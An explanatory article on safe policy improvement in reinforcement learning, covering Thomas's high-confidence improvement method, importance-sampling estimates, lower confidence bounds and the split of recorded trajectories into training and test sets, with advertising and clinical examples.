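# Batch and incremental safe reinforcement learning with a safety test before each policy update

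## Improving a policy in use without replacing it with a worse one

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The goal is to use records of past decisions and their results to improve on a decision rule already in use, with little risk of installing a worse one. One family of methods limits this risk with a statistical test. A new rule replaces the current one only if the records show, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that it performs at least as well as a set standard.

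Suppose a company uses software to choose which advertisements visitors to a web page see, and can change the software's rule once a week. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) estimates that a small company would record about 25,000 episodes in a week. In one of his examples, the rule in use had a click rate of 0.432%. From 100,000 episodes recorded under that rule, he estimated that a different rule would have a click rate of 0.484%. Because such an estimate can be much too high by chance, he also computed a lower bound that the new rule's true click rate should exceed with 95% confidence. The bound was 0.447%, still above the old rule's rate, which is a reason to make the change. If the bound had been 0.42%, a cautious company would have kept the old rule despite the higher estimate.

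A bad week of advertising means fewer clicks. Thomas's other motivating case is treating a disease that is sometimes fatal, where the policy in use is doctors' current practice and the data are records of past patients. The same statistics apply, but a change for the worse does far more harm.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy, written π, is the program's decision rule. For each situation s, it gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a. A trajectory is the record of one complete episode, such as one visitor's session or one patient's course of treatment. It contains what the program observed, what it did, and the reward that followed each action. The reward is a number that someone has to define, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

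The return sums up a trajectory in a single number. It adds the rewards, and it may multiply the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, then rescale the sum so that every return lies between 0 and 1:

R(τ) = (Σₜ γ^(t−1) rₜ − R₋) / (R₊ − R₋)

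Here τ is the trajectory, rₜ is the reward at step t, and R₋ and R₊ are lower and upper limits on the unscaled sum. In a small test problem from Thomas's dissertation, a program has at most 100 steps to move from the top left corner of a four-by-four grid to the bottom right. Most squares give a reward of −1, one gives −10, one gives +1, and the final corner gives +10. A path of three moves down and three to the right collects −1, −1, −1, +1, −1 and +10, which sum to 7 with γ = 1. Thomas uses the loose limits R₋ = −1,000 and R₊ = 109, so the scaled return is 1,007/1,109, or about 0.91. Rescaling does not change the ranking of policies.

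Two trajectories under the same policy will usually have different returns, because the policy picks actions at random and the world responds partly at random. Comparing policies therefore requires their expected return, written ρ(π), which is the average return over infinitely many trajectories. ρ(π) can't be observed directly, but if a policy has been running for a while, the average of its recorded returns is a decent estimate. A policy that has never run must be evaluated from trajectories recorded under another policy, called the behavior policy, usually with a reweighting technique called importance sampling.

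All of this needs a model in which past episodes are informative about future ones, usually a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible starting state, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a rule for the rewards. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the history that helps to predict what comes next. Often the program has only partial information about the state, just as a doctor has to guess at a disease from symptoms and test results. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process. In both models, the probabilities stay fixed from one episode to the next. Thomas gives an example in which they change. If bacteria have become resistant to a drug since the hospital recorded its data, the old records will make the drug look better than it now is.

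### One batch, successive batches, and learning at every step

A bad policy matters more the longer it takes to replace. An online learner interacts with the world and may revise its policy after every step. A batch learner produces one policy from a fixed set of trajectories, with no further access to the world. The growing-batch setting, which some authors call multi-batch, lies between these two. A fixed policy collects a batch of trajectories, the learner adds them to its existing data and updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

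Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most practical problems fall between learning from a single batch and updating the policy constantly. Fully recomputing the policy at every step takes too much computation, and software that runs on many devices with little bandwidth cannot receive constant updates. They also doubt that any real application stops after a single update. In recommender systems, according to *MBCAL* (2019), online updating is typically infeasible, so data collection under a fixed policy alternates with policy updates. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, describe the same cycle for industrial control systems, where learning and deployment can repeat over the lifespan of a plant. The first batch often comes from a system that does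 not learn. For example, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from the logs of the older controller that the learned policy is meant to replace.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of Oralytics, an app that sends people prompts about brushing their teeth, in a registered clinical trial. Twice a day, an hour before each participant's usual brushing times, the policy decided whether to send a prompt. The main trial had 70 participants for 70 days each, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), which makes 9,800 decisions. Every Sunday the algorithm updated the policy using all the data collected so far. The developers call the algorithm online, but because it updated only weekly, it behaved much like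 a growing-batch one. With a safety test, the algorithm would change the policy on a Sunday only if the new policy passed.

A bad policy does more harm when updates are rare. Laroche and Tachet des Combes observe that an online learner can correct a bad intermediate policy promptly, whereas in the multi-batch setting it stays in place until the next round. At the advertising company, that means a week, or about 25,000 episodes. They add that a bad policy may also shrink the next batch, because people who have a poor experience with a system stop using it, leaving the learner with less data to correct the policy.

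Rare updates also leave time for a safety test between learning a policy and deploying it. In *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023) study learning in a few cycles with large batches of data, with clinical trials and self-driving vehicles in mind. They note that because learning is separate from deployment, practitioners can evaluate a policy's performance and risks before it runs.

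### What a safe algorithm promises

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose two numbers. The baseline ρ₋ is the expected return below which a policy counts as bad. The error level δ is the largest acceptable probability of ending up with a bad policy; in their experiments it is 0.05. Write Ψ for the algorithm and D for the recorded trajectories. The algorithm is safe if

Pr( Ψ(ρ₋, δ, D) is a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋ ) ≤ δ.

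The baseline, the error level and the policies that generated the data are fixed here. The trajectories are random, so the algorithm's output is too. The statement therefore means that if one could collect the data afresh many times and run the algorithm on each collection, it would return a bad policy in at most a fraction δ of the runs. Thomas and colleagues require this to hold however the user sets the algorithm's other parameters. They allow only the assumption that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. They call an algorithm semi-safe if it needs a further assumption that is false but reasonable, such as that an average of many returns follows a normal distribution.

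No algorithm could meet this definition if it had to return a new policy every time. If the user sets ρ₋ higher than the expected return of the best possible policy, every policy is bad, and an algorithm that always returns one is wrong with probability 1. With too little data, an algorithm may also be unable to tell good policies from bad ones, even if good ones exist. Thomas and colleagues therefore allow the algorithm to return "No Solution Found" instead, and in practice the current policy then stays in use.

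An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is safe for every ρ₋ and δ because it never returns a bad policy, but it is useless. A good method must also return good policies often, which the definition of safety does not require. For example, on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the strictest version of the 2015 method met its safety guarantee with 50 trajectories by never changing the policy.

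Evaluations should report two rates, as *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does. Its mistake rate is the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and its improvement rate is the probability of returning one strictly better. Both are needed because an algorithm that always returns the baseline has a mistake rate of zero but never improves the policy.

The definition is also weaker than it sounds. With δ = 0.05, it guarantees with 95% confidence that a safe algorithm will either return a good policy or return none, which does not mean that a policy it returns is good with 95% confidence. Thomas shows this with an algorithm that answers "No Solution Found" with probability 1 − δ and otherwise returns a policy, with ρ₋ set above what any policy can reach. Over a thousand runs, it would return about 50 policies, all of them bad, and still satisfy the definition. In a less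 extreme case, if an algorithm returns a policy in 10% of runs and a bad one in 5%, half of the policies it returns are bad. In his dissertation, Thomas renamed his method from "high confidence policy improvement" (HCPI, the name still in use) to "safe policy improvement" because the old name suggested that an improvement would come with high confidence.

The safety guarantee also depends on the baseline. Thomas and colleagues usually set ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. This suits an owner who mainly wants assurance that learning will not make things worse, but the estimate can be wrong. If the initial policy's true expected return is 0.32 and the estimate is 0.30, a new policy at 0.31 counts as good even though it is worse than the initial policy. Much of the later literature compares the new policy directly with the old one and allows some shortfall. In *Robust Probabilistic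 Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new policy must, with a required confidence, come within an admissible error ζ of the baseline policy's performance in the true decision process. When ζ is above zero, a method can meet this standard and still return a slightly worse policy.

The fallback to the existing policy is also used outside advertising. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies it to language models that produce N answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. Under its rule, N is set above 1 only when a lower confidence bound on the gain over the plain model is positive, and otherwise stays at 1. The paper's no-harm guarantee is asymptotic (it holds in the limit of large samples), whereas the 2015 definition requires a bound that holds at whatever sample size the user has.

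### Other things that people call safety

Expected return is an average, so a new policy can raise it while doing very badly in rare cases. Suppose the current dosing policy gives every patient a return of 0.80. A new one gives 99 patients in 100 a return of 0.90 and the other a return of 0, for an average of 0.891. If ρ₋ is 0.80, the new policy is good by the definition above, and with enough data it will pass the test.

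Ruling out the hundredth patient's outcome requires a constraint that certain states never occur, or occur only with a stated small probability. Control theory has methods for enforcing such constraints, some of which guarantee that a system will never enter given regions of its state space. Thomas explains that these methods typically require substantial knowledge of how the system moves from state to state, such as a differential equation or an approximate model with a known error. Nobody has that knowledge about visitors to a web page. Methods that test policies on recorded returns don't need it, but they give no guarantee about any particular state.

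Another kind of safety requirement limits the total harm done during exploration, when a learner tries unfamiliar actions. The harm might be overdoses in a trial or damage to a machine. A safety test before each update does not cap this total and affects it only indirectly. The test keeps most bad policies out of service, so the trajectories recorded between updates mostly come from policies that perform at least as well as the baseline on average.

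The test also does not check whether the reward measures the right thing. If the reward is based on clicks and misleading advertisements get more clicks, a policy that shows more of these advertisements will have a higher expected return and will pass the test.

### One update and many

The advertising company would work in a weekly loop. It runs the current policy for a week, records the trajectories, and divides them into a training set and a test set. It uses the training set to find one promising candidate policy, and the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's expected return. If the bound is at least ρ₋, the company deploys the candidate. Otherwise, it runs the current policy for another week. HCPI selects and tests a candidate once, while Daedalus, from the same 2015 paper, repeats the whole loop.

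Repetition makes it necessary to say what δ refers to. Let Eₖ be the event that the k-th update accepts a bad policy. A per-update guarantee bounds each of these events by itself:

Pr(Eₖ) ≤ δ for every k.

A run-wide guarantee bounds the probability that any of them happens over the whole series of K updates:

Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_K) ≤ δ.

The run-wide guarantee implies the per-update guarantee, but not the reverse. Thomas and colleagues claim the per-update guarantee for Daedalus. At δ = 0.05 and one update a week, it allows up to 2.6 bad acceptances a year on average (52 × 0.05). A manager deciding on this Sunday's change may find that tolerable, but a hospital that wants to run the loop unattended for a year would need the run-wide guarantee.

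## Estimating an untried policy's performance from old data

The safety test needs a lower bound on the candidate's expected return, but every recorded trajectory comes from another policy. If the advertising company's current software shows advertisement A to half of its visitors and the candidate would show it to 90%, the records contain too few sessions with A and too many without it to represent the candidate. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting each session with A 1.8 times (0.9/0.5) and each session without it 0.2 times (0.1/0.5).

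### The importance-weighted return

Write π for the candidate and π_b for the behavior policy. The candidate's expected return is a sum over all possible trajectories τ:

ρ(π) = Σ_τ Pr(τ|π) R(τ)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Pr(τ|π_b) leaves the sum unchanged:

ρ(π) = Σ_τ Pr(τ|π_b) · [Pr(τ|π) / Pr(τ|π_b)] · R(τ)

The right-hand side is an expected value over trajectories recorded under π_b, so an average over the records can estimate it. The ratio in brackets may look impossible to compute, because the probability of a trajectory depends on how visitors or patients respond, which nobody knows. But those response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Only the policies' own action probabilities remain:

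w(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

This product is the importance weight, and X = w(τ)R(τ) is the importance-weighted return. The expected value of X is ρ(π), so the average of X over n recorded trajectories is an unbiased estimate of ρ(π) for any n. The calculation needs no model of the environment and works even if the program sees only part of the state. The average can include trajectories from several behavior policies, provided each weight is computed with the probabilities of the policy that produced the trajectory. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) analyzes several reinforcement learning methods based on this classical statistical technique.

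The user has to know the probability that the behavior policy gave to each action it took. Software can log these probabilities, but nobody has such a log for doctors' decisions. If the probabilities are estimated instead, the performance estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

The behavior policy must also sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. Suppose the old software always showed advertisement A, with an average return of 0.4, while the candidate would show A and B equally often, and B would have an average return of 0.1. The candidate's true expected return is 0.25, but every recorded session gets a weight of 0.5, so the estimate averages 0.2. The difference arises because the records contain no sessions with B. Thomas proves that missing actions can only lower the expected estimate, since the omitted terms are probabilities multiplied by returns that are never negative.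 A lower bound computed from the weighted returns therefore remains valid, although it gets looser as more of the candidate's actions are missing from the data.

### Why long trajectories need so much data

Now let each trajectory have three steps. At every step, the candidate takes its usual action with probability 0.9, and the behavior policy takes that same action with probability 0.5. The possible weights are:

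| Steps with the candidate's usual action | Share of recorded trajectories | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 5.832 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.648 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.008 |

The average weight is necessarily 1, but seven in eight trajectories have a weight below 1, and the remaining eighth account for 73% of the total.

With 20 steps, the largest weight is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. A trajectory gets this weight if it takes the candidate's usual action at every step, which happens in about one in a million recorded trajectories but in 12% of trajectories under the candidate. A typical recorded trajectory, with ten usual and ten unusual actions, has a weight of about 0.00004. The weights therefore have a heavy upper tail, with most values near zero and a few enormous ones that raise the average.

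The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. In this example, the expected squared weight is 1.64 for one step and 1.64ᵀ for T steps. Even if every return were exactly 1, an estimate with a standard error of 0.01 would require about 34,000 three-step trajectories or about 200 million 20-step trajectories.

Thomas shows the same pattern in the four-by-four grid, where episodes last up to 100 steps. From 500,000 trajectories recorded under a policy that picks directions at random, he estimated the performance of a much better policy, whose true expected return was 0.900. The weighted returns also averaged 0.900, but about 70% of them were close to 0 and the largest was 68.3, even though no actual return can exceed 1. With only a few trajectories, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

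The number of steps matters less if the two policies mostly take the same actions. In another of Thomas's experiments, both policies were nearly deterministic and nearly optimal in the same way, and the estimates were good despite the long episodes. The estimates failed when the data came from a mediocre policy and the candidate was near-optimal. The candidate followed one particular trajectory about half the time, but that trajectory had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the mediocre policy and did not appear in 4 million recorded episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating a policy requires data only along the trajectories that policy would produce, which were missing here.

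### The three lower bounds of 2015

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, can turn the weighted returns into a lower confidence bound, but in the grid that bound is too loose to be useful. It subtracts b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the sample mean, where b is the largest value a single weighted return could take. The weight could in principle grow almost fourfold at each of 100 steps, so b is about 9 × 10⁵⁹. Even with 500,000 trajectories, the inequality would subtract more than 10⁵⁷, while the return being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

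Thomas and colleagues offer three bounds that avoid this problem. Their first, which they call the concentration inequality (CI) approach, replaces every weighted return above a cut-off c with c itself. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on ρ(π). The capped values lie between 0 and c, which makes c the relevant range instead of b. With Ȳ for the sample mean of the capped values and V for their sample variance, the bound is

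Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the middle term is about 0.09 for c = 100 and about 109 for c = 127,000. A large cut-off makes the bound useless, but a very small one also harms it by removing most of the mean. The best value depends on the data, but the proof requires c to be fixed independently of the trajectories used in the formula. The method therefore chooses c from a small part of the data (a twentieth in the 2015 paper, a fifth in Thomas's dissertation) and computes the bound from the rest. This split is in addition to the division into training and test sets. Thomas compares his method with an earlier one by Bottou and colleagues, which sets the cut-off at the fifth-largest weight in the same data and so loses the exact guarantee. In Thomas's grid experiments, Bottou's method also gave looser bounds than the CI approach did with the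 same estimator.

The second approach is Student's t-test, which uses the uncapped values:

X̄ − t · s/√n

Here X̄ is their sample mean, s is their sample standard deviation, and t is the 95th percentile (for δ = 0.05) of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula is exact if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true for large n, but a heavy upper tail can mean that a great many trajectories are needed. With fewer trajectories, the t-test is usually too cautious. A sample without any of the huge values has a mean that is too low, and a sample with one of them has a large standard deviation, which lowers the bound. Thomas and colleagues warn that the error rate can still exceed δ in some cases.

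The third approach, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, estimates the distribution of the sample mean by resampling the data. It draws n values with replacement from the n recorded ones, takes their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. The lower bound is a low percentile of these means, adjusted for bias and skewness. The method assumes that the resampled distribution is the true one, but a rare trajectory with an enormous weight can't appear in any resample if it's missing from the records.

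The CI approach counts as safe because its error rate is at most δ for every sample size, given independent trajectories, nonnegative weighted returns and known action probabilities. The t-test and BCa are only semi-safe because they rely on assumptions about the distribution of the sample mean. Thomas and colleagues argue that the error these assumptions add may be minor when the environment changes over time, since even the safe bound is then only approximate.

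To compare the CI approach, the t-test and BCa, they drew samples from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers, with shape 2, scale 50 and therefore a true mean of 100. They computed 95% lower bounds from 20 to 2,000 samples, with 100,000 trials. A bound above 100 is an error, and a 95% bound should produce errors in at most 5% of trials. The CI approach made no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while BCa's stayed around 5% throughout. For his dissertation, Thomas repeated the test with 5 to 2,000 samples and a million trials. The CI approach again made no errors, but he reports that BCa's error rate was above 5%, though close to it over most of the range.

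The rerun confirms that BCa can exceed the permitted error rate, though here it did so only slightly. The CI approach made no errors, but its bound is so cautious that it rejects many good policies that the other two methods would accept. The bound's last term alone subtracts about 2.7 standard errors of the capped mean, while the t-test subtracts about 1.6 in large samples.

The test is also easier than many reinforcement learning problems. Thomas describes the gamma distribution's upper tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but the distribution's standard deviation is only 0.7 times its mean, compared with about 140 times for the 20-step weights above. BCa's good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that its error rate stays near 5% on long trajectories, whereas the safe bound doesn't depend on such evidence.

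### Per-decision and weighted importance sampling

Some of the variance is avoidable. A click on a visitor's third visit cannot depend on which advertisements the software showed later, yet the full importance weight includes those later choices. Per-decision importance sampling gives each reward a weight based only on the actions up to that point:

Σₜ γ^(t−1) rₜ · Π_{j≤t} π(aⱼ|sⱼ) / π_b(aⱼ|sⱼ)

The estimate is still unbiased after the usual rescaling. In the 20-step example, the maximum weight on a reward at step 3 falls from 127,000 to 5.8. On Thomas's 500,000 grid trajectories, the largest single estimate fell from 68.3 to 1.6, and the smallest was 0.8.

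However, this improvement is hard to use in the safe bound. If rewards can be negative, a large weight can multiply a negative reward, and the per-decision estimate no longer has a useful lower limit. In the grid, it could in theory be as low as −10⁵⁸. The cut-off method can't handle large negative values because it caps only large positive ones. Thomas therefore subtracts the smallest possible reward from every reward before weighting, and adds the same total back afterwards. The estimate then can't fall below zero, but on the grid data most of the gain disappears, and the largest value is 60.5.

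The problem does not arise when the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe recommendation systems at Adobe with such rewards, and they use the per-decision version in most of their applications.

Weighted importance sampling keeps the full weights but divides by their sum instead of by n:

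Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and one huge weight can no longer push it above every observed return. In most of Thomas's comparisons, its mean squared error was several orders of magnitude smaller than that of the ordinary estimate. But the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which reflects the behavior policy's performance rather than the candidate's. As trajectories accumulate, the average weight approaches 1 and the bias disappears, provided that the behavior policy sometimes takes each action the candidate can take. Otherwise, the bias can remain and can be dangerous. In the example where the old software only showed advertisement A, the weighted estimate settles at 0.4, although the candidate's true expected return is 0.25.

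The CI approach needs independent terms whose expected values do not exceed ρ(π), so it cannot use the weighted estimate. BCa can, because it works for any statistic you can recompute on resampled data. In Thomas's experiments, BCa with a weighted per-decision estimate gave the tightest bounds of all the methods, but bias affected the results in one case, where the behavior policy's expected return was about 0.97 and the candidate's about 0.90. With few trajectories, the average lower bound exceeded the candidate's true performance because the method was in effect bounding the behavior policy's performance.

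Thomas considers this tolerable for policy improvement. If the baseline ρ₋ is the behavior policy's performance, a lower bound on that performance will rarely exceed it, so the candidate will rarely pass by mistake. The argument is sound for that baseline, but it fails if the user sets ρ₋ well below the behavior policy's performance, since a bad candidate could then pass because of the old policy's returns.

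The advertising example in Thomas's dissertation used both kinds of estimate. A weighted per-decision estimate gave the predicted click rate, and the CI approach with the shifted per-decision estimate gave the lower bound. In the simulator that produced the data, the new rule's click rate was about 0.496%, slightly above the prediction. Trajectories were short, with at most ten visits per person, which helps explain why 100,000 of them were enough for a useful bound.

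### Tighter bounds since 2015

Most later researchers have tried to use more information than the weights alone provide. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that importance-sampling bounds can need prohibitive amounts of data, for example in robotics. It combines the bootstrap with learned models of how the environment moves from state to state. On two test problems, the method needed far less data than the existing bounds, but its confidence levels are approximate.

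A doubly robust estimator uses a model and importance weights together. For a problem with a single decision, it is

q̂(s, π) + w · (r − q̂(s, a))

Here q̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the reward for action a, and q̂(s, π) is the average prediction over the candidate's actions. The weight now multiplies only the model's error. If a session has a weight of 5.8, a reward of 0.80 and a prediction of 0.75, the weighted term is 0.29 instead of 4.64. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

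*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives conditions under which such an estimator reaches the smallest possible variance without assuming a particular form for the model. Roughly, the error in the estimated weights times the error in the predictions must shrink faster than 1/√n. The survey also reports Kallus and Uehara's result that the smallest attainable variance grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of steps. This improvement relies on the Markov property, which lets a method weight states and actions, rather than whole histories, by how often each policy reaches them.

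That is a large gain for long episodes, but the results hold in the limit of large samples, so a safety test built on them would be semi-safe. The method also has to estimate the new weights, and it is less general than the 2015 bound, which holds even when the program has access to only part of the state. Doubly robust estimates cannot go directly into the cut-off formula, because the correction term can be large and negative.

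*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) replaces importance weights with the candidate policy's Q-function, which gives the expected future reward after each action in each state. It uses the data to compute a set of functions that contains the true Q-function with high confidence, then finds the lowest and highest expected reward that any function in the set implies. To make the computation practical, it searches only a restricted class of smooth functions, so the bounds depend on whether the true Q-function belongs to that class.

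*PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals from recorded and synthetic trajectories together. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revisits the model-based bootstrap for problems small enough to list every state in a table.

Other researchers have sought tighter bounds that still hold exactly at any sample size. Much of this work concerns contextual bandits, where each episode is one decision, such as which advertisement to show during a visit. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound on a policy's performance from the weighted estimate by bounding both the estimate's bias and its random error. On synthetic and real datasets, this bound was tighter than the main alternatives and led to better choices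 among policies.

Betting-based bounds do not need a cut-off. The test of whether the candidate's expected return could be as low as some value v uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar. Each observation X multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(X − v), where the stake λ is between 0 and 1/v and may depend only on earlier observations. If the true value is v, the game is fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the true value is higher than v. The lower bound is the smallest v that this test has not ruled out.

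With v = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, a weighted return X of 0 multiplies the wealth by 0.6, and one of 5.8 multiplies it by 3.5. Because X is never negative, no single return can multiply the wealth by less than 0.6, and the method needs no upper limit on gains. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) points out that such a bound requires no knowledge of the largest possible weight.

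These bounds also form confidence sequences: with probability at least 1 − δ, they hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a user can check them as the data arrive. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) presented betting-based sequences nearly as tight as existing intervals that hold only at a single sample size or only in the limit, but it did not establish how quickly the sequences narrow. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) addresses that question with betting-based upper and lower bounds and a guarantee on the distance between them.

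The betting argument requires only nonnegative observations with the right expected value, so it also applies to the importance-weighted returns of whole trajectories. It would make better use of these returns than a fixed cut-off might, but it cannot make up for trajectories missing from the data. In the 20-step example, the one-in-a-million trajectory still accounts for 12% of the total expected weight, and a company with 25,000 episodes a week would wait about 40 weeks, on average, to see it once.

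## A single update: choosing one candidate and testing it on data set aside

Each of these lower bounds applies to one policy, chosen without looking at the trajectories used to compute the bound. That condition is easy to break because the recorded trajectories are also the only information about which policies are worth testing.

Thomas and colleagues explain the problem using an example with two bad policies. An algorithm tests both on all the data and returns one that passes, if any. Each test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ, but the algorithm makes an error if either policy passes. Its error rate can therefore be as high as 2δ, or 10% when δ = 0.05.

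A real search compares thousands of policies. Suppose ρ₋ is 0.32 and the search covers 1,000 policies, each with a true expected return of 0.30 and an estimate with a standard error of 0.02. To pass a t-test at δ = 0.05, a policy needs an estimate of about 0.353. A single policy picked in advance would reach this threshold with probability 0.4%. If the 1,000 estimates were independent, at least one would reach it with probability 98%. Estimates from the same trajectories are correlated, which lowers this probability in practice, but the search still favors policies whose estimates are too high by chance.

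In preliminary experiments, Thomas used all the data to find the policy with the highest lower bound, then compared that same bound with ρ₋. The error rates were much too high. He likens this to a scientist using data to form a hypothesis and then testing it on the same data.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and they usually correct for it by making each test stricter. A scientist may have to accept stricter tests, for example when a drug trial measures the drug's effect on each of several symptoms. HCPI avoids the problem by testing only one candidate, since an update requires only one good policy.

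### One candidate, one test

HCPI runs the advertising company's weekly loop once. It puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set. It uses the training set to pick a single candidate and the test set to compute that candidate's lower bound. If the bound is below ρ₋, it returns "No Solution Found".

The proof of safety relies on the candidate being chosen before the test begins, without using the test trajectories. If the candidate is bad, its lower bound reaches ρ₋ with probability at most δ. This holds for every possible training set, so it also holds for the algorithm as a whole. The guarantee is exact at any sample size if the bound comes from the CI approach, and approximate if it comes from the t-test or BCa.

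The proof does not depend on how the search works, so any batch learning algorithm could supply the candidate. A poor search may produce a candidate that fails the test, but it cannot push the error rate above δ. This bound holds only if the owner accepts the result of the first test. If the first candidate fails and the owner uses the training set to find another, then tests it on the same test set, the error rate can again reach 2δ.

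The two sets also have to be independent of each other. Theocharous and colleagues ensured this in their work with banks' websites by placing all of a user's visits in the same set. They needed three sets because their learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, did not improve steadily from one round to the next. After each round, they computed a lower bound from a validation set, and at the end they kept the policy with the highest bound. Because that bound was the highest of many, it was too optimistic to use as a guarantee, so they computed the final bound from a separate test set. At one bank, about 20,000 of the 200,000 recorded visits came from a policy that chose offers at random, and both the validation and test sets had to be drawn from these.

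Setting aside a fifth of the data for training weakens the safety test only slightly. The margin between an estimate and its lower bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, so a test on the remaining four fifths has a margin only about 12% wider than a test on all the data. An even split would make it 41% wider, though the larger training set would help to find a better candidate. Thomas calls the one-fifth share a heuristic and leaves open whether a better division exists.

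### Searching for a candidate that can pass

The policy with the highest predicted return is often a bad choice of candidate. It may differ so much from the behavior policy that its lower bound will be far below its estimate. The search in HCPI therefore scores each policy π in one of two ways:

- If the training data predict that π will pass the safety test, its score is its predicted expected return.
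- If they predict that π will fail, its score is its predicted lower bound.

Suppose ρ₋ is 0.32 and the search is comparing three policies:

| Policy | Predicted return | Predicted lower bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The search chooses B. Policy A has the highest predicted return but would probably fail the safety test, and C is a little more likely to pass than B but has a lower predicted return. If every policy would probably fail, the search would choose the one with the highest predicted bound, because it has the best chance of passing.

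Weighted importance sampling produces the predicted return. This estimate is biased, but that does not weaken the guarantee because the bias affects only the choice of candidate.

The search needs the number of trajectories in the test set to predict the lower bound. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories, 200 for training and 800 for testing, and a policy's weighted returns in the training set have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A t-test on 200 trajectories would give a lower bound of 0.33, while a t-test on 800 trajectories with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.365. If ρ₋ is 0.35, a search that used the training set's size instead would wrongly predict failure and might settle for a more conservative policy.

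Thomas and colleagues therefore write each bound as a function of m, the number of trajectories in the later test. For the t-test and the CI approach, they estimate the mean and variance from the training set but use m to calculate the margin. The best cut-off in the CI approach also depends on m, since a larger test set allows a larger cut-off. For BCa, they draw m trajectories in each resample rather than as many as the training set contains.

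Searching for the best candidate is a hard optimization problem. In the experiments, a vector of numbers determined each policy's action probabilities, and CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimizer, searched for the vector with the highest score. CMA-ES samples a group of vectors, shifts its sampling toward the better ones, and repeats. Thomas warns that this search may take too much computation for some problems. He suggests estimating the direction in which small changes to the policy would raise the score fastest, and considering only policies along that line.

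### Staying close to the initial policy

Because the training set is small, the search can overfit by choosing a policy that fits noise in the training data. It then predicts that the policy will pass easily, but the policy fails on the test set. The test prevents a bad update in that case, though the owner gains nothing from the data.

Thomas and colleagues limit overfitting by mixing every policy in the search with the initial policy π₀:

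μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s)

The mixing weight α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixed policy must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. If no single initial policy generated the data, Thomas suggests using as π₀ a policy that takes all actions with equal probability.

Mixing also keeps the importance weights small. Suppose the initial policy collected the data and showed each of two advertisements half of the time. With α = 0.2, the mixed policy shows each one with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so no step can multiply the weight by more than 1.2. Over 20 steps, the weight can reach at most about 38, compared with about a million without mixing.

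A small α also rules out large improvements, so the best value depends on the data. HCPI chooses α by cross-validation within the training set. For each α it considers, it divides the training set into as many as 20 parts, searches for a policy using all but one part, and scores that policy on the remaining part. It repeats this with each part in turn and adds up the scores. It then runs a final search on the whole training set using the α with the highest total. None of these steps use the test set, so the safety guarantee is unaffected. The drawback is the added computation, since 20 parts require 20 policy searches for every value of α.

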